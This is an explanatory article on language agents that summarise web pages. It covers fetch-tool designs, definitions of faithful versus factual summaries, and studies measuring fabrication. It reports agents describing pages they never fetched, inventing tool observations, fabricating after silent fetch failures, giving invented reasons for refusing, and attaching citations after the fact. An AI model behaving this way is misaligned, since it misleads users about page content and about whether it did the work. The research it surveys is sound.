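# Invented content when language agents fetch and summarise web pages

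## What does an agent do when it summarises a web page, and what counts as inventing content?

A language agent is a language model that can call software tools, read what they return and call more tools before it answers. Such agents are commonly used to read the web. A person may give an agent a page's address and ask for a summary, or ask a research agent (sold as "deep research") to search, read many pages and write a report with citations. Most people ask for a summary to avoid reading the page, so it is hard for them to notice when the summary contains something that was never on it. The error may be as small as one wrong figure or as large as a description of a page the agent never opened.

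Researchers usually call all of this "hallucination", a word that also covers much else. Telling the cases apart requires knowing exactly what text reaches the model and defining invention in relation to that text.

### One request, step by step

In a fictional example, a user gives an agent the address of a notice on Eastmere council's website and asks for a summary. The notice contains four facts: Mill Lane bridge will close to motor vehicles on 8 March, it will reopen on 19 March, Route 14 buses will use Station Road in the meantime, and the repairs will cost £86,000.

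The harness is the program between the user and the model that reads the model's tool calls, runs them and returns the results. It starts by sending the model the user's message and a description of each available tool. One of these is a fetch tool, which takes a web address and returns the page's text, or an extract or summary of it. The model writes a short structured request that names the fetch tool and gives the address, then stops. The harness contacts the council's server and adds whatever comes back to the conversation as a tool result, even if it is an error message or an empty string. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes the summary. The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer that contains no tool request. The run log is the record of every call, result and message.

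The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude family of AI models. Claude receives a description of the tool and the tool's output, but not the code that produces the output.

The model therefore works from a tool result rather than the page itself, and the two can differ in ways the model may be unable to detect. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes several such differences for the company's own tool. The tool does not render pages that depend on JavaScript, the code many sites use to assemble their text in the visitor's browser. It keeps copies of pages and may return an old one. Developers can also cap the length of a result, and the tool cuts off the rest. A cap can save them money because companies bill for models by the token (a word fragment), and Anthropic estimates that an average web page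 is about 2,500 tokens and a 500-kilobyte research paper about 125,000.

Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a likely example of the stale-copy problem. Slack's documentation listed limits of 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude linked to the correct page but kept giving the limits as 101 rows and 10,000 characters, even after the developer repeatedly switched models and asked again. The developer's best explanation was that the tool had returned an old cached copy. If so, Claude's figures were wrong for the current page even though it accurately reported what the tool returned.

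The model writes a summary by continuing the text in its context, whether or not that text includes a tool result. It can produce one from only an address and a request for a summary, so a fluent summary is not evidence that the agent fetched the page.

### Plain text or a second model's answer

Fetch tools come in two common designs. Strands Agents' *strands.vended_tools.web_fetch.web_fetch*, the reference page for a fetch tool in an agent-building toolkit, describes both. In "markdown" mode, the tool strips out scripts and styling and returns the page as clean text. In "agentic" mode, the default, the main agent sends a question along with the address. A second model reads the page and answers the question, so the main agent never receives the full page.

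Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the second design. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, worked out the steps by watching the program run. It downloaded the page, converted it to simple text, cut that text to 100 kilobytes, and passed it to Haiku 3.5, a small, fast Claude model. Haiku was instructed to answer concisely and only from the content supplied, to limit each quotation to 125 characters, and to paraphrase everything else, so the main model received mostly paraphrase. Shilkov guessed that the motives were lower cost, fewer copyright problems, and some protection against pages that carry hidden instructions for agents. Anthropic's current reference for Claude Code's tools still describes this design, explaining that Claude does not see the full text of most pages and that the reply it receives can omit anything it did not ask about.

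Suppose the main agent asks the second model only for the date Mill Lane bridge will close. The second model answers "8 March", so the main agent has just one of the four facts to write a summary from.

The second model can also make mistakes. If it misreports the repair cost as £68,000 and the main agent repeats that figure, the main agent has accurately reported what it received, so comparing its summary with the tool result won't reveal the error. Finding it requires the page text that the second model read, which a run log may not include. The comparison is simpler with the plain-text design because the tool result is the page text, or as much of it as survived.

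Some products fall between the two. *Web fetch tool* describes an option in which Claude writes code to filter the page before reading the text. An independent tester's *Platform Comparisons* found that GitHub Copilot's fetch tool returned excerpts ranked by relevance, which it occasionally reassembled inaccurately. Of the six products in that comparison, only Anthropic's API included the raw tool result in its response. For the other five, an outsider has to infer what text the model received.

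### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the text the agent received supports every statement in the summary. A statement is factual if it is true, whether or not the page contains it.

The distinction comes from research on summarisation that predates agents. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied systems that compressed a BBC news article into one sentence. They counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, but exempted paraphrase and anything a reader could infer from the article. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the article and extrinsic if it added material from outside it.

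Some extrinsic additions are true. One system, summarising an article about the race for London mayor, correctly added the year 2016, which the article never mentioned. (The same sentence also named a Conservative MP who does not exist.) Maynez and colleagues called this kind of correct addition a "factual hallucination" and found no consensus on whether summarisers should be allowed to make one. They favoured allowing it when it improves the summary, because people draw on background knowledge when they summarise, and doing so makes a sports report better, for example. In their own data, however, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those systems were far weaker than current models, so the figure is a poor guide to today's error rate. The lasting objection is that a person who asks for a summary of a page wants to know what is on it, and cannot tell an unmarked addition from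 the rest. An agent can avoid this problem by labelling the addition as background.

The word "hallucination" has since come into wider use. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces its drift from output with no basis in the input to output that is false. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both senses but distinguishes "faithfulness" from "factuality" hallucinations. Using one word for both is unhelpful for web agents, because it would cover both an agent that garbles a correct notice and one that accurately repeats a council's typing error.

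"Fabrication" is more precise. It means stating as page content, or as a tool's finding, something that no tool result supports. The word doesn't imply intent to deceive, and it covers a single wrong digit as well as an imaginary page. Grounding is the link between a statement and the tool result that supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defines such a link, first for standalone statements and then for sentences that depend on their context. The second step matters in practice because nobody can check "it reopens on the 19th" against the notice without first working out what "it" refers to and which month the writer meant.

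### Six summaries of one notice

| Summary | What the agent received | Faithful? | Factual? | Fabrication? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. "Mill Lane bridge closes to motor vehicles on 8 March and reopens on 19 March. Route 14 buses will use Station Road. Repairs will cost £86,000." | The full notice | Yes | Yes | No |
| B. As A, but with a cost of £68,000 | The full notice | No | No | Yes |
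| C. As A, plus "The bridge dates from 1911", which is true | The full notice | No | Yes | Yes, if the agent presents it as part of the notice |
| D. Word for word the same as A | Nothing, because it made no fetch | No | Yes | Yes |
| E. Word for word the same as A, but the council has mistyped 29 March as 19 March | The full notice, error included | Yes | No | No |
| F. "I could not read the notice because the council's server timed out." | A timeout error | Yes | Yes | No |

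Summary A would stay faithful if it added that the bridge will be shut for eleven days, since that follows from the dates.

The altered cost in B is an intrinsic error, a kind that anyone with the source can catch. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives a similar example, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and the summary says the regulator rejected it.

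The construction date in C is a harder case because it is extrinsic, and the notice can neither confirm nor refute it. A checker who has only the notice would have to treat "1911" and a false "1931" the same way. That is a good reason to hold page summaries to the strict standard, even though it means rejecting some true statements.

Ordinary evaluation misses case D. The agent might have picked up the closure from words in the web address and guessed the rest from earlier roadworks. A complete match with A is improbable, but a shorter summary could easily be correct. The wording would not show that it was a guess, so the evidence has to come from the run log. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, bases the definition of fabrication on that log. A run counts as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its answer asserts a result that a tool would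 have supplied. Refusals and statements of intent do not count. Gurram also showed that comparison with a reference text can be very unreliable. The stored references in that benchmark described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without containing the answer. A simple text match passed 63.4% of one model's answers, while a check of the actual calls and values passed 5.6%. Better references would have caught many of the wrong answers but would still have passed a lucky guess.

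The user in case D got correct information but was still misled about how far to trust the agent, because they think it read the notice. The agent would have written with the same confidence if the council had chosen other dates.

Citations have a version of the same problem. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a source supports a statement from whether the model relied on that source. It calls the second property "faithfulness", a different sense of the word from the one above. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) demonstrates the difference. Khan and Bhuyan gave a small model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered correctly and cited an article on Heath Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman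 cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there. Evidently, a model can arrive at an answer first and attach a plausible source afterwards.

In E the fault lies with the council. The agent did what the user asked, and only a second source could have exposed the error. Some studies, however, grade answers against the truth and would still mark this one wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, sort final answers into correct, fabricated and honest failure by comparing them with known right answers. By that rule D would pass as correct, and E would probably count as a fabrication. One of their examples is a borderline case. A tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported $32,000 as the total "across all rows" when the true total was $48,750.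 The sum matched the rows the agent had received, but nothing supported its claim to have covered every row. Because studies differ in how they grade such cases, their fabrication rates are not directly comparable.

F is an honest failure report: it admits that the content could not be obtained and gives the true reason. Both parts matter to Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, who studied what models do when a tool returns nothing usable. They ask whether a response presents a value, whether it warns that the value may be unreliable, whether it declines to give one, and whether the tool result bears out the reason for declining. The answers produce four labels:

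- An honest report declines and gives a reason that the tool result supports.
- An unfaithful refusal declines and gives a reason that the tool result does not support.
- A hedged response presents a value with a warning.
- A fabrication presents a value without one.

Sethi and colleagues define the dishonest rate as the share of responses that are either fabrications or unfaithful refusals. If the agent in F had replied that it was not permitted to open council websites, it would have invented its reason for not answering, even though it made up no facts about the bridge. They also count it as fabrication when a model repeats a garbled tool result. If a tool returns "#Zx!!" where an account balance should be, and the model reports the balance as "#Zx!!", the statement is unsupported even though it matches the tool result.

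### Where invention can enter

The first point where invented content can enter is the tool call. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model by default determines on each turn whether to call a tool or respond directly, so an agent can skip the fetch and produce summary D. In a harness that made skipping easy, Gurram found this kind of fabrication in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

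A call can also fail. A signalled failure comes with an error notice, such as a timeout or a server error. An unsignalled failure reports success but lacks the content, as when the council's site returns only a cookie banner. Under one prompt, Sethi and colleagues recorded no dishonest responses to signalled failures, but up to 45.3% for one unsignalled type. Harness authors can accidentally hide the signal. For example, Anthropic's fetch tool reports errors inside a response whose outer status is "success", so a program that checks only the outer status will treat a failed fetch as successful.

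An agent may also receive only part of a page. If the Eastmere notice is cut off after its second sentence, the agent has the two dates but not the bus diversion or the cost. It may make up the missing details, or it may present the two dates as the whole notice. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for accepting damaged data on first contact without retrying or flagging it. The Strands tool leaves a visible marker where it truncates a page, at 50,000 characters by default, so the model can at least detect the cut. Other tools are less helpful, and *Platform Comparisons* describes agents that claimed to have retrieved a whole document but could not show it.

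Even when the full text arrives, the model can still alter or add to it while summarising, as in B and C.

The last point at which an agent can invent content is when it works from notes on many pages. In Claude Code, a main agent can give reading jobs to subagents, each with its own separate conversation. Anthropic notes that the main agent receives only their final results, without the tool calls behind them. Suppose one subagent correctly summarises the Mill Lane notice and another correctly summarises a notice about a different bridge. The main agent can still attach the £86,000 to the wrong bridge, and it has only the two notes to check against.

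## Why do agents describe pages they never fetched?

In May 2024 Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted the address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. The model, GPT-4o, invented the entire summary. In *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, the software developer Simon Willison traced the failure to The Verge's robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors may access. The file blocked ChatGPT's browsing tool from the whole site.

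The case is a simple example of the failure, though OpenAI has since released several generations of newer models. The model had the article's address but not its text, and a user who hadn't written the article himself might well have believed the result. Nobody outside OpenAI could see the run log, so it is unclear whether the model tried to open the page and was refused, or never tried.

### What an address gives away

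A year earlier, when ChatGPT had no web access, Willison (2023) ran a cleaner test, described in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*. He asked for summaries of four articles on the news site Ars Technica, using addresses he had made up. The words in two of the addresses had Taylor Swift secretly being a panda or discovering a new breed of panda, and ChatGPT refused both as fictional. The third had her arguing for science education in March 2023, and ChatGPT refused it, saying the event had not happened yet. When Willison changed only the year, to 2021, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Swift had tweeted her support for science teachers during a conference. Given the same address, GPT-4 described an opinion piece that Swift had written for Ars Technica.

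The refusals were also misleading, because they depended on how plausible the address looked, and a user could easily mistake them for failed lookups. Willison, who had used ChatGPT since its launch, still briefly wondered whether it could read the web after all. He could find no pattern in when GPT-4 would refuse. It declined to list the processors on a Microsoft page, correctly explaining that it had no web access, yet it summarised the imaginary Swift article without any warning. Microsoft's Bing handled the Swift address better. It searched for the words in the address, said the article was not available, and offered other material about Swift.

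Language models continue text, and an address is a good hint about the text that follows it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, built a model on this idea. For one large collection of web pages, they placed each page's address in front of its text during training. If *c* is the address and *x* is the text, made up of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the model learns

p(*x* | *c*) = p(*x*₁ | *c*) × p(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *c*) × … × p(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁, *c*)

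The probability of each token depends on the address and the tokens before it, so it is the same whether or not a page exists at that address.

Keskar and colleagues then gave the finished model CNN addresses that didn't lead to real articles. One contained the words "us-president-meets-british-pm" and a date. The model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair when the date was in 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron when it was in 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May when it was in 2018. When an address contained the words "star-spotted", the model wrote an astronomy story if the site was CNN and a story about a sighting of Winona Ryder if it was an entertainment site. The model had 1.63 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

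A page's title helps a model invent its content as much as its address does. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) introduced Grover, a model that wrote the body of a news article to match a given site domain, date and headline. A research agent often has all three for pages it has not opened, because search results list them.

Both of these models were trained on articles with addresses or headlines deliberately placed in front, and a commercial model may not have been. More recent experiments confirm that an address carries usable information, but they also suggest that the words in it may not be the main source of the benefit. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full addresses in front of its documents needed only 60 billion tokens of text to match the test performance that normally took 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality gave no such speed-up. But *Metadata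 Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested scrambled addresses with no readable words in them, and found evidence that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. So the training benefit is not good evidence that models learn to read the words in an address. They probably don't need separate training for this, since a model that understands English can get a lot from "mill-lane-bridge-closure-march" wherever it appears.

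From those words, an agent asked about the Eastmere notice could identify the bridge, the event and the month. Council notices follow a formula, so it could add a plausible bus diversion and reopening date. It would have no source for the £86,000 repair cost, but it could easily write a figure of about the right size.

### An answer written before the tool runs

All of this explains how a model can describe an unread page, but not why an agent with a working fetch tool would do so. In Gurram's experiments, the largest set on this question, a design fault in the harness explained most of this behaviour.

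Many early agents used a format called ReAct, in which the model writes its steps as ordinary text under fixed labels. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) describes the usual cycle: a "Thought", an "Action" that names a tool and its inputs, an "Observation" that holds the tool result, and eventually a "Final Answer". The harness is supposed to write the observation, but because "Observation" is the next label in a familiar pattern, the model may well fill in the text itself unless something stops it. The usual safeguard is a stop sequence, a string whose appearance makes the software halt the model's output immediately.

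Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in a course on building agents, shows what happens when no stop sequence ends the model's output after a tool call. A Llama 4 model received the description of a weather tool and a question about the weather in London. In a single output, it wrote the tool call, an observation that London was partly cloudy at 12°C, and a final answer repeating this. No tool had run, and the weather function had not been written yet. With a stop sequence at "Observation:", the output ended right after the tool call. A dummy function then returned "sunny with low temperatures", and when this result was pasted in, the model reported it instead.

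Gurram's harness set no stop sequence. It also had a parser, the component that reads the model's text, which looked for a final answer before it looked for an action. If an agent in this harness had to summarise the Eastmere notice, the failure would go like this:

1. The model writes an action asking for the notice.
2. Nothing halts the output, so the model carries on and writes a final answer with dates, a diversion and a cost.
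3. The parser finds the final answer and accepts it.
4. The harness ends the run without ever executing the action.

Nine of the thirteen models Gurram tested were proprietary. Those nine produced 469 runs with no executed tool call, and in 462 of those runs the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. "Skipped call" is a slightly misleading name for these 462 runs, since the model did write a tool call. It also gave its final answer without the tool's result, and the harness accepted that answer.

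Other harnesses guard against both parts of the fault. LangChain's *create_react_agent*, a function from a popular toolkit for building agents, adds the stop sequence by default, and its documentation gives preventing hallucination as the reason. A LangChain parser for the same format also has an error message for output that contains both a final answer and a usable action. A stop sequence can still fail. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models kept writing past the "Observation" keyword, probably because of how they split text into tokens. The paper's system added a version of the prompt that used "Response" instead, and its harness chose the stop sequence according to the model.

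LangChain now describes its ReAct function as older and poorly suited to production. Most current agents instead use native tool calling, in which calls are structured requests rather than plain text. *MCP-AgentBench* describes this design as ending the run only when the agent gives an answer without a tool call, so an answer written next to a call doesn't end the run.

Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, called tools in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% under native tool calling, so the switch removed about five-sixths of the runs without a call. The comparison didn't measure fabrication, so it doesn't show how many invented answers the switch would prevent, but a model that has received a tool result at least has something real to report.

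### Thirteen agents with simulated tools

Gurram's study found fabrication rates of 0 to 42.5%, depending on the model, but these rates reflect each model combined with a faulty harness. They come from simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools, not web pages, and cover only runs in which the agent received no tool output.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, all runs | Fabricated, runs without a call |
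| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | no such runs |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11.0% | 28 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 24 of 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% | 29 of 120 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% | 52 of 78 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 131 of 190 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% | 97 of 126 |

The third column comes from a fixed rule and the fourth from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge also flagged nearly every run that the rule flagged, but the rule missed about a third of the runs that the judge flagged. The figure for Gemini-2.0-Flash is 38.5% under the rule and 65.5% under the judge. Gurram treats the rule's figures as lower bounds and the judge's as provisional, because no person has yet checked them.

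Models that made fewer calls generally fabricated more. But the fourth column separates how often a model skipped the call from how often it then invented a result, which the overall rate combines. GPT-4o-mini often failed to call a tool, but it invented a result in only about a quarter of those runs. Empty answers, unfilled placeholders and refusals did not count as inventions. GPT-4.1-mini usually called the tool, but almost always made something up when it didn't. Its fabrications are harder for someone reading a page summary to notice, because they are rare and look like its normal answers.

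Gurram took these runs from an experiment on a separate question, in which he replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong value, such as a different city. The swap probably had little effect on the fabrication rates. He made it after the model had written the call, so runs that never executed a call had nothing to swap. A second check, based on the run log, classed about half of Gemini-2.0-Flash's runs as fabricated whether or not the arguments were altered.

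In a pilot by Gurram, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without any successful tool call about as often with real tools as with simulated ones. Each model did the same 80 tasks under both conditions, and the real tools included DuckDuckGo web search. These answers occurred in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The overall difference was well within the ten-point margin Gurram had set in advance for calling the conditions equivalent. GPT-4.1, however, improved by 8.8 points with real tools, and its margin of error was too wide to show equivalence. In 23 of the 33 pairs of runs with different outcomes, one run called a tool and the other didn't, so the runs diverged before any tool could behave differently.

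This gives some reason to think the finding also applies to web fetching, since it can hardly matter whether a tool is real if the agent never receives a result from it. The type of request could matter, though. A web address is full of clues about the page's content, so a page summary may well be easier to fake convincingly than the temperature in Mumbai, where the request gives no clue to the answer. The pilot can't settle this because it used search rather than fetching from a given address.

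The thirteen models range from GPT-3.5-Turbo to models from 2025, and none is close to the leading systems of late 2026. The rates are therefore a poor guide to current products, but the design fault could still affect any harness that reads tool calls out of plain text.

### How scoring hid the missing calls

This kind of fabrication is easy to detect in principle, because the run log contains no executed call. But word matching, one of the methods first used on these runs, mostly missed it. When Gurram checked the log instead, Gemini-2.0-Flash's score on the same 306 runs fell from 63.4% to 5.6%.

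Under word matching, an answer passed if the opening of the stored reference appeared near the start of the answer, or if the answer contained one of the reference's first few longer words. A reply could therefore pass the "Weather analysis for Mumbai" task by including the word "weather", even if its forecast was invented.

Gurram's replacement checks that the agent called the right tools, that the calls ran with the right inputs, that any change the user asked for took place, and that the values in the answer match what the tools returned. He could automate this because the simulated tools always give the same output for the same input, which let him recompute the correct result. Gemini-2.0-Flash had executed no tool in 94% of the 306 runs. Under the new check, o3-mini came top with 77.1%, although word matching had given it 54.3% and ranked it below Gemini-2.0-Flash. One weakness is that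 Gurram developed the check while looking at parts of the same data.

Human annotators also missed some of these runs. Three annotators labelled 100 runs as correct or incorrect and were unanimous on 91. Where Gurram's check could be applied, its result differed from their majority verdict in 18 cases. Comparison with the recomputed tool results supported the check in 16 of these and was inconclusive in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result. The annotators had only the task descriptions to judge by, much like a user who reads a summary without opening the page.

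Missing calls can be mistaken for a strength. In an early version of the analysis, Gurram credited Gemini-2.0-Flash with rejecting 95% of the wrong values inserted into its tool calls, but the model had made so few calls that there was rarely a chance to insert one. A run-time monitor that Gurram tested could not catch these runs either, because it compared answers with tool results and these runs had none.

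### Missing calls under native tool calling

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) suggests that the harness is only part of the cause, because the problem persists even with native tool calling. Soni tested 19 models, most of them newer than Gurram's, on 1,000 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, 750 of which needed a tool.

In each of the 750 cases, Soni had the simulated tool return a value that contradicted what the model had probably learned in training. For example, a tool might give a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggested about $180. A model that answered $180 had either not called the tool or not used its result. The model received the question and a set of tools, and could choose whether to call one. If it did, the harness ran the tool and returned the result before prompting for the final answer. This meant that writing an answer early could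 not prevent a requested call from running, which had happened in Gurram's harness.

Soni sorted the failures into three types: the model made no valid call, it called the tool but did not use the result, or it used the tool but added invented data. The table shows each type as a share of the 750 tasks for seven of the models.

| Model | No valid call | Result ignored | Invented additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
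| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.13% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.42% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.1% | 2.7% | 0.13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Across the 19 models, 11.8 to 28.5% of tasks ended without a valid call, while only 0.13 to 2.42% had invented additions after a valid call. In 17 models, tasks without a valid call were more than twice as common as both kinds of later failure combined. The two exceptions were Llama 3.1 models from 2024. Some of the other models are also old, including the Qwen2.5 family, and even the newest in the table are behind the best systems of late 2026.

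Soni's finance prompt clearly told the models to call a tool for any specific value and not to answer from memory. But he let the models decide whether to make the call, although many interfaces let a developer force one. Training may also contribute if it rewards a confident answer more than an admission that the model hasn't looked.

The skip rates of 11.8 to 28.5% cover more than invented answers, though. Soni's instructions told his LLM judges to count refusals as skipped calls, along with calls that the model wrote as plain text and the harness never ran. A judge following them would also count a run in which the model called a different tool from the expected one, and each subject area had nine tools to choose from. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98% of the questions that needed none, so it was not reluctant to use tools, yet its "skip" rate was 20.6%. The most likely explanation is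 that many of those skips were calls to the wrong tool. An agent with a single fetch tool would have fewer chances to make that mistake.

In some cases, the model skipped the tool call and plainly invented the result. Soni left a small model called glm-4-9b out of the main ranking because it made no properly executed calls on the tasks that required them. In several answers it still wrote "Per", followed by the name of a tool and a plausible value. The prompt had asked for that format, so the model could write what looked like a sourced answer without having a source. Page summaries can go wrong in the same way when a prompt asks for phrases such as "according to the page", which an agent can easily write without opening the page.

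*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on 1,969 unsolved research questions in biomedicine. DeepSeek-V4 used no tools on 31.3% of them but failed to attempt an answer on only 0.8%, so it must have answered at least 30% of the questions from memory. On a harder set, two of the three models used no tools on over 60% of questions (62% for DeepSeek-V4 and 65% for GLM-5.1). These higher figures may be less worrying, because the two models also declined to answer about as often, so many of the runs without tools were probably refusals. The third model, Qwen3.6, used no tools on 22%. Answering from memory is not fabrication unless the agent presents the answer as something it found. Still, these results suggest that newer models don't reliably look things up even when they have the tools to do so.

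### From short results to long pages

Taken at face value, Soni's results indicate that most of the risk comes before the tool result arrives. Once the models had received a value, they seldom added invented details. Even counting only the runs with a valid call, the highest rate of such additions is about 3%. If page-reading agents behave the same way, the most useful check on a summary is whether the agent fetched the page at all.

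The first half of that probably carries over to web pages. An agent decides whether to call a fetch tool the same way it decides whether to call a stock-price tool, and it decides before it knows how long the result will be.

The low rate of invention after a call is much less likely to carry over to web pages. Soni's stock-price tool returns seven labelled fields, and the prompt required an answer of a few sentences that quoted the values exactly. The agent has little to select or compress, and an extra number stands out. To summarise a page of several thousand words, the agent must decide what matters, combine distant passages, and paraphrase nearly all of it. Each of those steps can introduce errors that don't arise when copying a share price. Soni also defined invented additions fairly narrowly, as structured details such as figures, dates, names and table rows, so a summary that overstated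 a page's conclusion might not have counted.

The traps also differ from ordinary pages. Soni chose values that conflict with what a model is likely to remember, and the conflict seems to have mattered most in finance. The 17 models other than the two Llamas ignored the tool's result in a median of 12.24% of finance tasks, against 0.68% of cybersecurity tasks. These figures come from a strict text rule that sometimes marks faithful paraphrases as failures. Soni suggests that remembered prices and ratios may compete with the returned ones, but warns against treating finance as inherently harder. A page about a well-known company might create the same conflict, but the Eastmere notice would not, since a model is unlikely to remember anything about Mill Lane bridge. Wrong details in an agent's account of the notice would have to come from something else, such as a careless paraphrase or a guess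 about a missing paragraph.

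## What do agents do when a fetch fails or returns only part of the page?

Every tool in Soni's tests returned a clean value. On the open web, a fetch tool may return an error, a login form, a cookie banner or the first third of a page, and the agent has to work out whether it has read the page. Agents are mostly honest about a failure when they get an error message, unless the user presses them for an answer. They do much worse when a failed call returns what looks like a successful result.

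### How web fetches fail

A web server's reply starts with a three-digit status code. The code 200 means success, 404 means the page does not exist, and 401 and 403 mean the visitor is not allowed to see it. If the harness passes an error code to the model, the model receives a signal that the fetch failed. If the server sends 200 with something other than the page, the code does not indicate a problem.

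| Failure | What an agent might receive instead of the Eastmere notice | Signalled? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout or server error | An error message | Yes |
| Blocked request | A 403 error, or an "access denied" page with code 200 | Sometimes |
| Bot check | A page asking visitors to prove they are human | Sometimes |
| Login wall | An error, or a login form with code 200 | Sometimes |
| Missing page | A 404 error, or the council's homepage with code 200 | Sometimes |
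| Page that needs scripts | The council's menu and footer, with nothing between them | Usually not |
| Cookie wall | A consent banner | Usually not |
| Cut-off text | The first two sentences | Depends on the tool |

Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often fetches on the live web fail without an error code. In October 2026, Zhang requested 7,293 pages with a simple program that, like many fetch tools, doesn't run JavaScript. Servers answered 60.2% of the requests with code 200, but 20.9% of those responses lacked the page's main content. A language model labelled the responses and probably marked slightly too many as lacking the main content. When a second model reviewed a sample from one part of the data, the estimate for that part fell from 25.5% to 20.0%.

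Together, these figures mean the program got usable text from just under half of the pages. This understates the success rate in everyday use, because about two-thirds of the addresses were sources that AI systems had cited in a 2023 dataset, and many of those links no longer worked or belonged to publishers that block automated visitors. Results were much better for pages that websites list specifically for AI agents. Over 90% of those returned code 200, although about a tenth of these responses were unusable.

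On popular sites, the largest group of unusable responses came from pages that need scripts. The program received what Zhang calls a shell, the frame of a page without its article or product listing. A browser got the main content for 75% of the shells in Zhang's data. The fetch tool in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, does not run scripts either, and OpenClaw's *web fetch* recommends a browser tool for pages that need them and for pages behind a login. *Needle in the Web* (2025) reports that three open-source research agents often got empty responses or error messages instead of full pages.

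Missing pages are another common source of false successes. Zhang asked each site for a random address that could not exist, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned code 200. Some sites may soon do this deliberately. *make your documentation readable by ai agents*, a guide from the web-hosting company Vercel, recommends answering an agent's request for a missing page with code 200 and a list of similar pages. The list is more useful than a bare error, but the model then has to detect from the text alone that it hasn't received the page it asked for.

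Some failures are easy to recognise from the text, whatever the status code. For example, a page that asks visitors to prove they are human is not a council notice. Zhang asked Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, what each of a sample of responses contained. It recognised 11 of the 12 bot checks but only a third of the 48 shells, and labelled most of the rest as normal content. An agent in the middle of a task may do worse, since nobody has asked it to look for failures. A shell may also include the heading "Mill Lane bridge closure" and the council's name, and a model can invent a plausible notice from little more than that.

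### When the tool loses the page

Sometimes the server delivers the page, but the software around the model fails to pass it on. The fetch tool in Picoclaw, an open-source AI agent, downloaded pages correctly but gave the model only a line such as "Fetched 5000 bytes from", followed by the address. The model never received any of the page's text, so it made up the content. The contributor punishell found the cause and submitted a short fix in pull request 208, which describes the bot as "constantly hallucinating" when users asked it to visit a website.

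The accurate byte count probably made things worse, because it confirmed that the fetch had worked and was a believable size for a short page. The model had the page's address, and nothing in the result suggested that it should report a failure.

Before version 2.1.212, Claude Code could pass the text of an error message to Claude as if it were the page's content, according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted by Zyte, a web-scraping company. An error signal can also be false. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes nine calls in which Google's page-reading tool downloaded a whole page from the researchers' own server but reported an error. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then told the researchers it could not access the page. This was an honest failure report, because it matched the only evidence the model had.

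A model can also correctly report that text is missing but give the wrong reason. *Agent platform comparisons* describes a test in which Anthropic's fetch tool cut a page off at about 20,700 characters, and the model attributed the missing text to JavaScript. A user who believed this would switch to a browser, when the right fix was to raise the limit or fetch the rest.

Users usually can't see which of these things has happened. Dachary Carey built the Agent Reading Test to help them find out. Its web pages contain marker strings that begin with "CANARY-". The agent reads the pages and lists the markers it saw, and a form compares that list with the full set. Markers account for 16 of the 20 points, and a person judges the rest from the agent's answers.

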